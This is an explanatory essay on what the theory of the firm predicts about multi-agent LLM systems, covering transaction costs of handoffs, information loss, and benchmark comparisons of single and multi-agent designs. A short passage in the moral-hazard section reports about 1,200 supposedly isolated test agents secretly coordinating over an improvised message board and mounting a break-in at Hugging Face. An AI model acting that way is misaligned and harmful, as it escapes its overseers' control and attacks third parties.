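# What the theory of the firm predicts about the structure of multi-agent AI organizations

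## The theory of the firm and multi-agent AI systems

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that explains why companies exist, how large they grow, and how they divide work and authority among their people. Economists developed it for human workers, but in the last few years software engineers have faced similar questions when running several copies of a large language model (LLM, the type of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) side by side on one task. They must choose how many copies to run, what each one does, how much each may decide, and how to check the result.

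Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that engineers should not rely on trial alone but also draw on research into human organizations, provided they adapt it to LLMs. LLMs have no bodies and no human upbringing, and they do not reliably keep to their initial role over a long exchange.

### Coase's question and his answer

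The theory of the firm began when Ronald Coase, a British economist, asked why anyone needs an organization if prices can coordinate production. Economists of his day described the economy as a system that "works itself". When a good is scarce, its price rises, and people and materials move towards it without anyone planning the movement. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that this description fails inside a company, where a workman moves from one department to another because a manager orders him to, regardless of prices.

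The question was topical because Lenin had said that the Russian economy would run as one big factory. Many Western economists called that impossible, although the West had some very large factories of its own. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase recalled this puzzle and said he had found his solution in the summer of 1932, when he was twenty-one.

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market takes work. The parties have to discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect the goods and settle disputes. Economists now call the costs of doing this transaction costs. A firm saves part of them by replacing many contracts with one, in which the employee agrees, for a wage, to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. The contract states only those limits, so it is most useful when the buyer of a service cannot yet know what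 he will want. For example, a shop that hires a programmer for a year cannot list in January the faults she will have to repair in June. Coase rejected the explanations that some people accept lower pay to take orders or that others pay to give them, because most people seem to prefer being their own master and bosses draw salaries.

Coase then had to explain why one big firm does not carry out all production. He gave three possible reasons. The cost of organizing each further transaction may rise as the firm grows. The person in charge may make more mistakes about where to put people and materials, and inputs may become more expensive for a large firm because small firms have attractions of their own. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out that transaction on the market or inside another firm. AI could lower both costs, so this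 rule alone does not determine whether firms will grow or shrink.

The literature on the theory of the firm has always been short of evidence. In 1991 Coase complained of "blackboard economics" and quoted two leading theorists of the firm who had called the ratio of evidence to theory in their field very low. With groups of AI agents, an experimenter can run the same task under five different structures while keeping the agents, tools and budget the same, which nobody can do with companies.

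### Transaction costs, delegation and team production

Later economists extended Coase's argument, and three of these extensions bear on AI. Transaction cost economics, developed mainly by Oliver Williamson, is the study of which exchanges belong inside an organization and which outside. Williamson's main addition concerns investments that are worth little outside one relationship. Once a supplier has built a machine that suits only one customer, that customer can push to renegotiate the deal, and the fear of this is a reason to bring the work in-house. The term "transaction cost" can also be used in a wider sense that includes work inside an organization. It then means the cost of arranging any exchange or transfer of work: finding the other party, specifying the job, agreeing on terms, and checking and correcting the result.

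The theory of delegation is about what happens after one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent. "Agent" here means a role that a lawyer, an employee or a piece of software can fill. The principal usually knows less about the work than the agent does, and its instructions cannot cover every situation that may arise, so economists call them incomplete contracts. If the work is also a burden to the agent and the principal cannot observe it, the agent has a reason to do less of it, a problem known as moral hazard.

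Team production is joint work whose output nobody can trace to each member's contribution, as when two people carry a piano. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that such teams need a monitor, and that the monitor will do the job properly only if it is the residual claimant, the party that keeps what is left after paying everyone else. Bengt Holmström later proved that sharing the whole product among the members does not restore full effort.

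### LLM agents and five ways to arrange them

An LLM by itself turns one piece of text into another. It becomes an LLM agent when a program runs it in a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model itself directs the process. It uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the steps in advance.

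Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop down formally. At step *t* the agent has a history $h_t$, which begins with the description of the task. The model maps this history to an action $\alpha_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the program appends both:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

If the history is longer than the model can process, the program cuts part of it. The remaining text is the agent's context, which is all that is available to it when it chooses its next step.

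An online shop that wants to accept payment in a second currency has to change three parts of its software: the database that stores prices, the code that charges the customer's card, and the pages that the customer sees. The parts have to agree on details such as whether the database holds a price as 12.50 or 1250, and which part does the rounding. The shop can give the whole job to one agent, which reads all three parts into one context and changes them in turn. It can also use an orchestrator, an agent that splits up work and assigns it, with three sub-agents that each receive one part. Schluntz and Zhang name changes across several files as a typical use of this second pattern, because nobody can predict which files will need changing. A handoff is the passing of a task, and any information that goes with it, from one agent to another. The second design has three handoffs from the orchestrator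 to the sub-agents, and three reports back.

An AI organization is a group of LLM agents that work on a common task under some division of roles or authority. Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four such organizations, which differ in which agents can message which others.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody; there is one agent and one context | One agent changes the database, the payment code and the pages in turn |
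| Independent | Each agent reports to a final collecting step, never to another agent | Three agents work in parallel, and the last step joins their outputs without comparing them |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each sub-agent | The orchestrator assigns three parts, reads the results and sends back what does not fit |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other agent | Three agents exchange proposals over several rounds until they agree |
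| Hybrid | As in centralized, with some messages between sub-agents | The orchestrator assigns the parts, and the payment agent can ask the database agent how it stores amounts |

Comparing these five arrangements lets an experimenter separate the effect of having an orchestrator from the effect of communication among equals. Kim and colleagues gave all five the same tools and the same total computing budget and tested them on six kinds of task, using models from 2025. On financial analysis, the centralized arrangement scored 80.8 percent higher than the single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the independent arrangement scored 70 percent lower than the single agent. On repairing real software faults, the task closest to the shop's, all four multi-agent organizations scored 2 to 15 percent lower than the single agent, though each test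 covered only twenty faults. No structure was best on every task, and the differences are large enough to justify looking for a theory of when each one works well.

### Three boundaries

Coase asked where a firm ends. With AI agents, the word "boundary" might mean any of three things, and people arguing about one often shift to another.

One boundary in a multi-agent system separates each agent's context from the next. A single agent can use everything it has read at every later step. According to Kim and colleagues, multiple agents have to compress their common context into messages, which loses detail. Suppose the database sub-agent stores a price of 12.50 as 1250 and reports only that the price table is finished. The payment sub-agent may then charge a customer a hundred times too much.

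An owner can instruct its own agents, read their contexts and switch them off, but it can't do any of this with someone else's agents. Xian and colleagues describe a design in which a software provider puts its own agent in front of its tools. The customer's agent asks the provider's agent for what it needs and doesn't have to learn the tools, so it can run on a less capable model. But the customer sees little of what happens on the provider's side, and agents from different providers may follow different safety standards.

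Coase wrote about the boundary between companies, which is created by law. The legal status of AI agents is not yet settled. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two options. A registered person or company could be legally responsible for everything an agent does, or the agent could itself become a legal person, with assets that a court can seize. Most of the new economic theory on AI and firms concerns the boundary between companies. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds the speed at which knowledge goes out of date to Coase's and Williamson's theories. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build a formal model in which companies become very large once AI agents coordinate well enough.

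The three lines, between contexts, between owners and between companies, can move separately. If the shop bought the company that processes its card payments, the two sets of agents would come under one owner and inside one company, but their contexts would be as separate as before and a careless handoff would lose as much information. When a private customer's shopping agent orders from the shop's agent, the order crosses a line between owners, but only one company is involved. An experiment in which a fourth sub-agent slows the work down is therefore evidence about contexts, but only weak evidence about the future size of companies.

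### What counts as one agent

Counting AI agents is harder than counting employees, because an employee has one brain, one memory and one name, which stay together. The shop's orchestrator and its three sub-agents may well be a single model, in that all four run on the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. They are also four running instances, each with its own context. The number of personas, meaning names and roles, depends on the instructions the designer writes. One instance can play the programmer and then the tester, while a thousand instances can answer customers under one name. Human organizations can also be counted at more than one level. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, points to corporations and their departments as agents composed of other agents.

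The right way to count agents depends on the question. Shared weights matter for errors, since copies of a model tend to make the same ones. If the question is about information, each instance counts separately because it cannot see what the others have read. For complaints and payments, the relevant unit is the account or name that outsiders deal with. Kim and colleagues count instances: a system has one agent as long as one instance controls a single loop, even if that instance stops to criticise its own work. This count follows the boundaries between contexts and is the most useful for comparing experiments.

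*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) shows by simulation that the number of economic participants in a multi-agent system depends on its rules. Sixteen providers of route planning and sixteen exact copies of their planners served eight customers, who posted sixty-four tasks that competed for four slots of computing capacity. Under the first set of rules, each copy became a new supplier that owned its skill and earned its own pay. Under the second, each copy was licensed capacity, so temporary executors without accounts did the work and the original owner collected the money. Under the third, each copy became a successor that shared the original's duties. The run with licensed copies ended with 24 economic participants and 64 short-lived executors, while the other two ended with 40 participants each. Routes, completion times and outcomes were identical in all three runs,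 so the technology alone did not determine the number of participants. Every task succeeded, so the simulation cannot show which rules would work best when tasks fail.

### Where copies of a model differ from people

Much of the theory of the firm rests on facts about people so familiar that economists seldom argue for them. Several of these facts may not hold for copies of an AI model.

Good programmers are scarce, and a firm that hires one takes her from another. Imas and colleagues contrast this fixed supply of human talent with AI skill, which anyone with access to the model can copy for the cost of computing. Copying weakens the third of Coase's three reasons why firms stop growing, the rising price of inputs, but does not affect the other two. Gurney expects computing power, time, access and checking to become the scarce resources instead of talent.

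LLM agents are also easy to hire. In Coase's account, an employment contract saves the parties from negotiating each job separately. An LLM agent doesn't negotiate with its owner and can exist for a single task, which removes one reason for keeping workers on. However, someone must still describe each task, and a new agent has no information about the previous task unless someone provides it.

Moral hazard arises in firms because employees have careers to look after and most would rather not work harder than they must. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can in principle choose an agent's reward, the score that training pushes the model to increase, so that the agent never gains by shirking. But developers cannot write down everything the reward should cover, just as two parties cannot write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what the trained model pursues. Imas and colleagues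 recount an example from cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 agents that the testers believed were isolated discovered a shared store of software packages. They improvised a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages, and organized a 700-agent break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents departed from their assigned task even though they had no careers to advance.

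People have limited attention, so one manager can direct only so many subordinates, a number economists call the span of control. An LLM agent reads far faster than a manager, but its context has a maximum length, and designers usually set a token budget, a limit on how many word fragments a system may read or generate on a task. Under a fixed budget, every message an agent reads about another agent's work leaves fewer tokens for its own work.

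Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that its owner cannot put into words. Copies of a model start from the same weights, so they don't need to explain their general skills to each other, and one instance can in principle give another its entire context. Imas and colleagues count this among the main reasons AI teams might escape the limits of human teams. However, the agents that Kim and colleagues tested passed messages rather than whole contexts, and an agent that received all of another's context would have to use part of its budget to read it.

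The theory also assumes that workers differ, which is easy to miss because people naturally do. Colleagues with different training notice different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same strengths and gaps, and Hadfield and Koh warn that the copies' errors may therefore not cancel out. Five copies checking a piece of work may be much less useful than five independent reviewers.

Researchers need experiments to find out how much these differences matter. Imas and colleagues write only that AI agents "need not share" the human limits. They also cite trials in which multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost context at handoffs or checked work badly.

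### Eight predictions

Xian and colleagues propose testing any organizational principle by checking whether a system that follows it scores higher on average, over a set of tasks, than the same system under a baseline principle. The theories above yield eight predictions that experiments can test in this way.

1. A task should stay with one agent unless the gain from splitting it exceeds the cost of specifying, handing over and checking the parts.
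2. Specialised roles pay where the parts of a task call for different knowledge and need little communication, and they pay less when the specialists are copies of one model.
3. As an organization adds agents, output per agent rises at first and then falls, and the turning point comes later the better the agents coordinate.
4. An orchestrator does best to leave a decision to a sub-agent that has better information about it and pursues nearly the same goal.
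5. When an orchestrator divides a goal, its sub-agents do what their instructions state and neglect what the instructions leave out.
6. Agents whose separate contributions nobody can observe hold back effort, unless effort costs them nothing.
7. A separate checker improves the work only if it can see enough to find the faults and has a reason to report them.
8. Owners use their own agents for work that is hard to specify or that requires investment in one particular partner, and buy from others where the task is standard and the result easy to verify.

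## Transaction costs: keeping a task in one agent or handing it over

Under Coase's rule, a firm grows until one more transaction costs as much inside the firm as on the market. Similarly, an AI agent should hand over part of its task only if the gain outweighs the extra work of briefing a second agent, having it read what the first has already read, checking its output and merging the result with the rest.

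Coase assumed that production needs several people, but an AI task often needs only one agent. An agent with the right tools can do the whole job without any exchange, so keeping the task in one agent may involve no transaction costs.

### What a handoff costs

Williamson divided transaction costs into those that come before a deal, such as drafting and negotiating the contract, and those that come after it, such as monitoring the other party and correcting an arrangement that no longer fits. Most of these costs have a counterpart between agents, and tokens are a convenient unit for adding them up. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens as an input to production, a means of payment and a unit of account, because agents use tokens to reason and providers bill by the token. It argues that in a multi-agent system the bottleneck shifts to transaction costs,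 especially the tokens that agents use to keep each other up to date and resolve conflicts.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers for the online shop that wants to accept a second currency. Suppose an agent must read 30,000 tokens to understand the shop's software, and each of the three parts of the task then takes 40,000 tokens of work. A single agent needs 150,000 tokens. An orchestrator with three sub-agents needs the same 150,000 plus the extra tokens listed in this table.

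| Between two companies | Between the shop's agents | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the contract | The orchestrator writes three briefs of 2,000 tokens and the sub-agents read them | 12,000 |
| Learning the customer's business | Each sub-agent reads 15,000 tokens of background that the orchestrator has already read | 45,000 |
| Reporting on delivery | Each sub-agent writes a report of 1,000 tokens and the orchestrator reads it | 6,000 |
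| Inspecting the goods | The orchestrator reads the changes themselves, 5,000 tokens for each part | 15,000 |
| Correcting what does not fit | The orchestrator reconciles the three parts | 6,000 |
| Total | | 84,000 |

More than half of the extra cost comes from re-reading. The table has no row for bargaining, because sub-agents with the same owner don't haggle over pay. It also has no row for lost information, because a detail left out of a brief adds no cost at the time. The consequences come later, when the shop has to make repairs or finds that customers have paid the wrong price.

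Williamson also held that the cost of a transaction depends on how often it recurs, how uncertain the circumstances are, and how much it requires investments that are useless elsewhere. A shop that adds a currency every month can reuse its briefs. If the shop's owner changes the requirements halfway through, the orchestrator has to tell every sub-agent, whereas a single agent has to be told only once. The specialised investment is the sub-agent's context. A sub-agent that has read the payment code is useful for the next question about payments and for little else. The sub-agent won't use this to renegotiate, as a supplier might, but the owner loses the investment whenever the program shuts the sub-agent down.

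### The break-even point

The shop's organization uses 234,000 tokens in all, 1.56 times as many as the single agent. Suppose the shop can tell when an attempt has failed, throws the failed attempt away and starts again. The expected cost of one success is then the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, and the two designs break even when

$$\frac{p_{\text{team}}}{p_{\text{single}}} = \frac{234{,}000}{150{,}000} = 1.56$$

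If the single agent succeeds half the time, the organization has to succeed 78 percent of the time. Lost information makes that rate harder to reach. If each of the three handoffs has a 5 percent chance of dropping a detail that ruins the result, all three avoid this only 86 percent of the time, so the agents would have to get everything else right in 91 percent of attempts to reach 78 percent.

If the parts are larger, with 400,000 tokens of work in each and the same 84,000 tokens of overhead, the organization uses only 1.07 times as many tokens as the single agent, and a success rate of 53 percent is enough to match the single agent's 50. In practice the overhead would grow somewhat, because larger changes take longer to check.

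Some owners care more about time than tokens. The three sub-agents work simultaneously, but the orchestrator still reads, briefs, checks and merges in sequence. If time is proportional to tokens, the small job finishes 21 percent sooner with sub-agents and the large one 61 percent sooner. An owner in a hurry might reasonably pay for sub-agents on the large job but not on the small one.

### Why messages cannot add information

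The direction of the information loss is easier to predict than its size. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves that, under certain premises, an agent with the full context can do at least as well as one that depends on messages. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that agents in an organization pass to each other. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$.

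The main premise is that the messages are a function of the context, $M = g(C)$. Chance may play a part, since a model can summarize the same text in different ways, but no other source of information about the answer may enter. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Summarizing or rearranging a text can preserve what it reveals about the answer, or lose some of it, but cannot add to it. It follows that the lowest error rate anyone could achieve from the context is no higher than the lowest anyone could achieve from the messages:

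$$P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$$

An agent that has the context can do exactly as well as a recipient that gets only messages about it, because it can write the same messages and apply whatever rule the recipient would have applied. In the shop, an agent that has read the price table could always act as if it had read only the report that the table is finished, but an agent with only the report cannot work out that the table stores 12.50 as 1250.

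This mathematics is uncontroversial, but it supports advice to engineers only if three further conditions hold. First, the recipient has to depend on the messages alone. If the orchestrator also passes on its whole context, the recipient loses nothing, but the organization has to read that context again. Second, the single agent has to use its context as well as possible. Third, the organization must not obtain any information that the single agent lacks.

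LLMs tend to miss facts in the middle of a long text, and irrelevant passages can mislead them. Tran and Kiela write $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ for the context that a model effectively uses, where a larger $\alpha$ means more damage. The full context $C$ is still at least as informative as either $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ or $M$, but the theorem does not rank $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ against $M$. Several agents that each read a short text well may therefore have more usable information than one agent that reads a long text badly.

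Information can also be available but hard to use. A shuffled phone book contains the same numbers as an alphabetical one, but finding a name in it takes far longer. The theorem assumes ideal decision makers with unlimited time, while Tran and Kiela apply it to agents with a token budget. A good summary can help such an agent find an answer with fewer tokens, even though it adds no information about the answer.

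The premise that messages depend only on $C$ fails whenever sub-agents do their own research. If three sub-agents search different databases and find results $O$, their messages depend on both $C$ and $O$, and may well reveal more about the answer than $C$ alone. A single agent could run the same searches, and the inequality would then apply to its enlarged context, but only if all the results fit. According to a post on the forum of Arize, an AI-monitoring software company, Anthropic reported in 2025 that multi-agent systems were most useful for work that divides into many parallel parts, exceeds a single context or involves many complex tools. It also reported that these systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent.

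### Experiments with equal thinking budgets

Many studies that favour multi-agent systems let them use more tokens than the single agent, so the benefit might come from the extra computing rather than the organization. Tran and Kiela removed this advantage by giving each design the same limit on thinking tokens, the text that a model writes while reasoning, not counting its instructions or final answer. Without using tools, the models answered questions that require several facts in a row, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. The questions came from two sets, FRAMES and the harder MuSiQue, and the four models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

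The experiment compared the single agent with five organizations. In the first, a planner split the question into steps and a chain of agents worked through them. In the second, agents solved subtasks in parallel. In the third, agents had roles such as solver and skeptic, and in the fourth, two agents debated. In the fifth, several agents answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. The table gives average accuracy over all four models and both question sets.

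| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Best organization at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (roles) |

With 100 tokens, none of the designs produced a useful line of reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead peaked at 3 percentage points and had almost disappeared by 10,000 tokens. In some cases, another design beat the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent on MuSiQue, compared with 41.9 percent for the single agent and 45.5 percent for a single agent instructed to consider ambiguities first. Across all budgets except the smallest, Tran and Kiela found the single agent either best or statistically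 tied with the best.

The main argument for the single agent is therefore that it tends to use less of its token budget, since its accuracy is similar. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 tokens of visible reasoning per question as a single agent and about 530 as a chain. The comparison also favors organizations, because the budget excludes instructions and other input, including the re-reading that was the largest cost in the shop example.

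Tran and Kiela also examined the errors on 1,175 MuSiQue questions. The single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent was right and the chain wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse was true on 72. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and things. This breadth helped when the single agent had not looked far enough, but it also led the chain away from the question. In 23 of its 124 losses, the chain wrote down the correct answer while reasoning but did not give it as the final answer. The single agent did the same in 9 of its 72 losses.

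One experiment tested the premise about long contexts by running Qwen3-30B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, on deliberately damaged text. The single agent stayed ahead when 30 percent of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the chain did clearly better when 70 percent were replaced. Masking tokens gave a similar result. When tokens were deleted, the single agent kept a small edge even at the heaviest level. It also led throughout when the text was padded with irrelevant sentences on the same topic, and these are much closer to what a working agent picks up over a long task. The crossover that the theory allows for does exist, but it appeared only under damage far worse than ordinary documents suffer.

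### One model playing every role

Dividing a task into roles might help even if dividing the context does not. Most AI organizations run every role on the same model and vary only the instructions, the tools and the order in which agents act. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) proves that a single agent can reproduce such a workflow by playing each role in turn within one conversation. When the workflow reaches the reviewer, for example, the program adds the reviewer's instructions to the conversation and the same model continues.

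The proof goes step by step. Let $b$ be the model, $p_i$ the instructions for role $i$, and $h_{t-1}$ the history before step $t$. In both designs the next message comes from the same probability distribution, $b(\cdot \mid p_i, h_{t-1})$. If the histories match up to one step, they also match after the next, and so by induction the complete transcripts have the same distribution:

$$H_T^{\text{single}} \overset{d}{=} H_T^{\text{multi}}$$

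The result holds under three conditions. Tools must always have the same effect when given the same input, the choice of which agent acts next must depend only on the visible history and tool results, and both designs must choose words by a fixed rule or with the same random numbers.

The notation further restricts the proposition, because every role reads the same history $h_{t-1}$. In the shop, each sub-agent sees only its own brief and its own part of the software. To copy the sub-agents exactly, the program would have to hide most of the conversation at each change of role. The practical version that Xu and colleagues describe keeps everything in view, so its reviewer has read the programmer's reasoning before looking at the code and may judge the code differently from a reviewer who hasn't. The proposition shows that separate instances are unnecessary when all roles share one history,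 but it leaves open whether separate contexts are useful.

Keeping one conversation also saves computing. While a model reads, it calculates intermediate results for each token, which engineers call keys and values. The program can store these in a cache, so that the model does not have to process the same text again at the next step. If $L_t$ is the length of the text visible at step $t$, $\Delta L_t$ the part of it that is new, and $\text{gen}_t$ the text that the model writes, the costs are roughly

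$$C_{\text{multi}} \propto \sum_t (L_t + \text{gen}_t), \qquad C_{\text{single}} \propto \sum_t (\Delta L_t + \text{gen}_t)$$

For example, suppose five roles act in turn on a shared text of 10,000 tokens, and each adds 1,000 tokens for the next to read. Five separate agents without a common cache process 10,000, 11,000, 12,000, 13,000 and 14,000 tokens, or 60,000 in total. A single agent performing all five roles processes the first 10,000 tokens once and then only the four additions, or 14,000 in total.

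Real savings are usually smaller because providers tend to discount cached text rather than make it free. Separate agents can also share a cache if they run on the same model and their contexts begin with identical text. In the shop, this could remove much of the cost of re-reading if every sub-agent started with the same background in the same order. Agents on different models cannot share a cache, so an organization that mixes models pays more for reading, but it may also have abilities that no single model can imitate.

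Xu and colleagues tested the idea mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning. The single agent did about as well as multi-agent organizations built on the same model, and it cost less. In a pilot, it also matched one workflow that combined GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. That workflow came from an automatic search, so a better mixture may exist.

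### Seven workflows on ten benchmarks

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared complete designs instead of holding the token budget fixed. The study rebuilt six published multi-agent designs on one software base and compared them with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each design ran three times on ten benchmarks, which had 3,302 tasks covering mathematics, reading, reasoning, coding, following instructions and looking up facts. Each agent run had the same step limit, but a design could start any number of runs, so its token use was a result of the experiment. Each design also ran once on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web research, reading files and using tools.

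| Design | Accuracy, ten benchmarks | Tokens per task | Accuracy, GAIA | Tokens per task, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | 37.6% | 460,000 |
| EvoAgent (revises its agents' instructions) | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% | 1,574,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% | 1,887,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% | 415,000 |
| Jarvis (a controller plans and assigns tasks) | 69.3% | 8,700 | 46.7% | 332,000 |
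| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | 39.4% | 469,000 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | 35.8% | 383,000 |

On the ten benchmarks, only EvoAgent was more accurate than the single agent, and it was more accurate in all three runs. Coase's rule applies at the margin, so the relevant figure is the number of extra tokens used per additional correct answer. EvoAgent used about 6,300 more tokens per task and gained 3.05 percentage points, so each additional correct answer took roughly 207,000 tokens, compared with an average of about 31,000 for the single agent's correct answers. Whether the extra answers are worth nearly seven times as many tokens depends on the task. The gain was also uneven. EvoAgent gave roughly 100 more correct answers per run, about 65 of them on a single benchmark of reasoning puzzles, but its accuracy on competition mathematics was 37 percent, compared with 49 percent for the single agent.

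ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and were less accurate overall. But ChatEval scored 85 percent on following precise instructions, against 63 percent for the single agent, and LLM-Debate gained almost 10 points on one coding benchmark. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used fewer tokens but had the lowest overall accuracy, so an owner would have to decide whether the tokens saved are worth the loss in accuracy.

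Fu and colleagues also examined 371 tasks from a ChatEval run on school mathematics in which the first agent had given a clear numerical answer. The discussion that followed turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into correct ones. In at least one case, the agents' replies still contained the correct answer, but it was lost when the replies were merged into the final output.

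The ranking changed on GAIA, where Jarvis solved 77 of the 165 tasks and the single agent solved 62. Jarvis also used fewer tokens. This fits the theory's exception for organizations that gather new information, since GAIA requires a lot of searching. However, the other designs had the same tools, and none did much better than the single agent. A 15-task lead in one run is also weak evidence. The single agent could call a helper for web research, so it did not work entirely alone.

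Newer models have not removed the cost difference. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports an October test of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on Vibe Code Bench, a software-building benchmark. Each model worked both alone and as an orchestrator with sub-agents. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. The difference between the team's score and the single agent's was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. The comparison should also include a single agent set to a higher reasoning effort, since the extra money could be spent that way instead.

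Better design can nevertheless lower transaction costs. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) compares an older and a newer multi-agent system at the software company Cursor, each building the database program SQLite from scratch. The better-coordinated system reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. The point at which handing over a task breaks even therefore depends on how well the agents are organized as well as on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that handoffs have the lowest transaction costs when one agent can call another like a tool, with a well-defined request and result. Agents stumble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

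### Cognition's change of position

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has argued both sides of this question. In June 2025 its co-founder Walden Yan published "Don't Build Multi-Agents". The article's first principle, according to the guide *Cognition / Devin*, is to share full records of what agents have done, not just individual messages. Yan explained the reasoning in an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), using the example of a team of agents copying the mobile game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, while another draws a bird from a different game. Both sub-agents have followed their instructions, but the bird and the background don't match.

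Yan thought better briefs would solve only part of this problem, because every action involves small decisions that nobody has written down. Two programmers working in parallel may choose different styles or ways of handling an error, even if both have read everything the orchestrator has read. The data processing argument does not cover this case, because the sub-agents lose no information at the handoff and the conflict arises from decisions they make afterwards. Yan preferred agents that work one after another, each with the full record of the previous one. Since that record eventually outgrows the context, Cognition trained a separate model to compress it. He accepted sub-agents that only read and report, for example by searching files, because they make fewer decisions that can clash, though even their reports may contradict each other.

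In March 2026 Cognition announced in *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) that Devin could divide a large task and assign the pieces to other Devins, which work in parallel on separate virtual machines. The company's reason was that an agent with too much in one session loses focus and does each subtask less well. The data processing argument allows for this failure of long contexts. The following month Cognition (2026) wrote that circumstances had changed since Yan's advice and that Devin now used a few specific multi-agent procedures.

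Yan's new article kept more of the old position than this sounds. According to the summary in ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), Cognition's systems work best when only one agent at a time changes the code and the others advise. The company dismissed free networks of negotiating agents as "mostly a distraction" and favoured a manager that splits up work and collects the results. Cognition's suggested uses for the parallel teams from March, such as testing each page of an application or replacing an icon library in independent batches, are jobs where a decision in one part rarely affects another. These teams seem to break the rule about one writer, but in such jobs parallel work saves time and merging the results takes little effort.

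Cognition did abandon the idea that agents should always share their context. One instance of Devin, its coding agent, now reviews another's code without seeing the conversation that produced it, and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58 percent of them severe. Cognition credits the reviewer's short context, which it says lets the reviewer check assumptions made by the agent that wrote the code. This is a reason to doubt that more context always helps, but the figures come from the company that sells Devin and include no comparison with a reviewer that had seen the full conversation.

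Cognition has since gone further towards long-running delegation with Devin Bots, launched in November 2026, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*). In April of that year, the company had named several communication problems it had not solved. One arises when a sub-agent discovers something that should change what the others are doing, such as that a price table stores amounts in cents. The sub-agent has to recognize that the discovery matters to the others and tell them in time, whereas a single agent would already have it in its context.

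## Division of labour: when specialised roles pay

Handing over part of a task has drawbacks, so an owner needs a gain that outweighs them. In human organizations, much of that gain comes from skill. A surgeon who operates every day is better at it than a family doctor who operates twice a year. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* with the division of labour. He argued that its main limit is the size of the market, since a village can't keep a surgeon busy, and many later economists agreed.

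In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1992) accepted that specialisation brings gains. But they argued that teams often stop dividing their work long before the size of the market limits them, because every extra specialist makes the team harder to coordinate.

### Where the two margins meet

In the model, a team of $n$ workers makes a product that requires a whole range of tasks, and a shortfall in one task holds up all the others. The workers divide the tasks equally, so each takes a share of $1/n$. They spend part of their time learning their tasks and the rest doing them. In a larger team, each worker has fewer tasks and more time to learn each one well. If the workers divide their time in the best proportion, output per worker is

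$$B(H,n) = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta}$$

Here $H$ is the workers' general knowledge, and $A$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. The exponent $\theta$ measures how strongly time spent learning a task raises output per hour.

Against this benefit, Becker and Murphy set a coordination cost per worker, $C(n)$, which rises with the size of the team. It includes misunderstandings between specialists, but also shirking and the bargaining power of a specialist whom the others can't do without. Net output per worker is $B(H,n) - C(n)$. The team has its best size, $n^*$, where one more specialist would add as much to the cost as to the benefit:

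$$B_n(H,n^*) = C_n(n^*)$$

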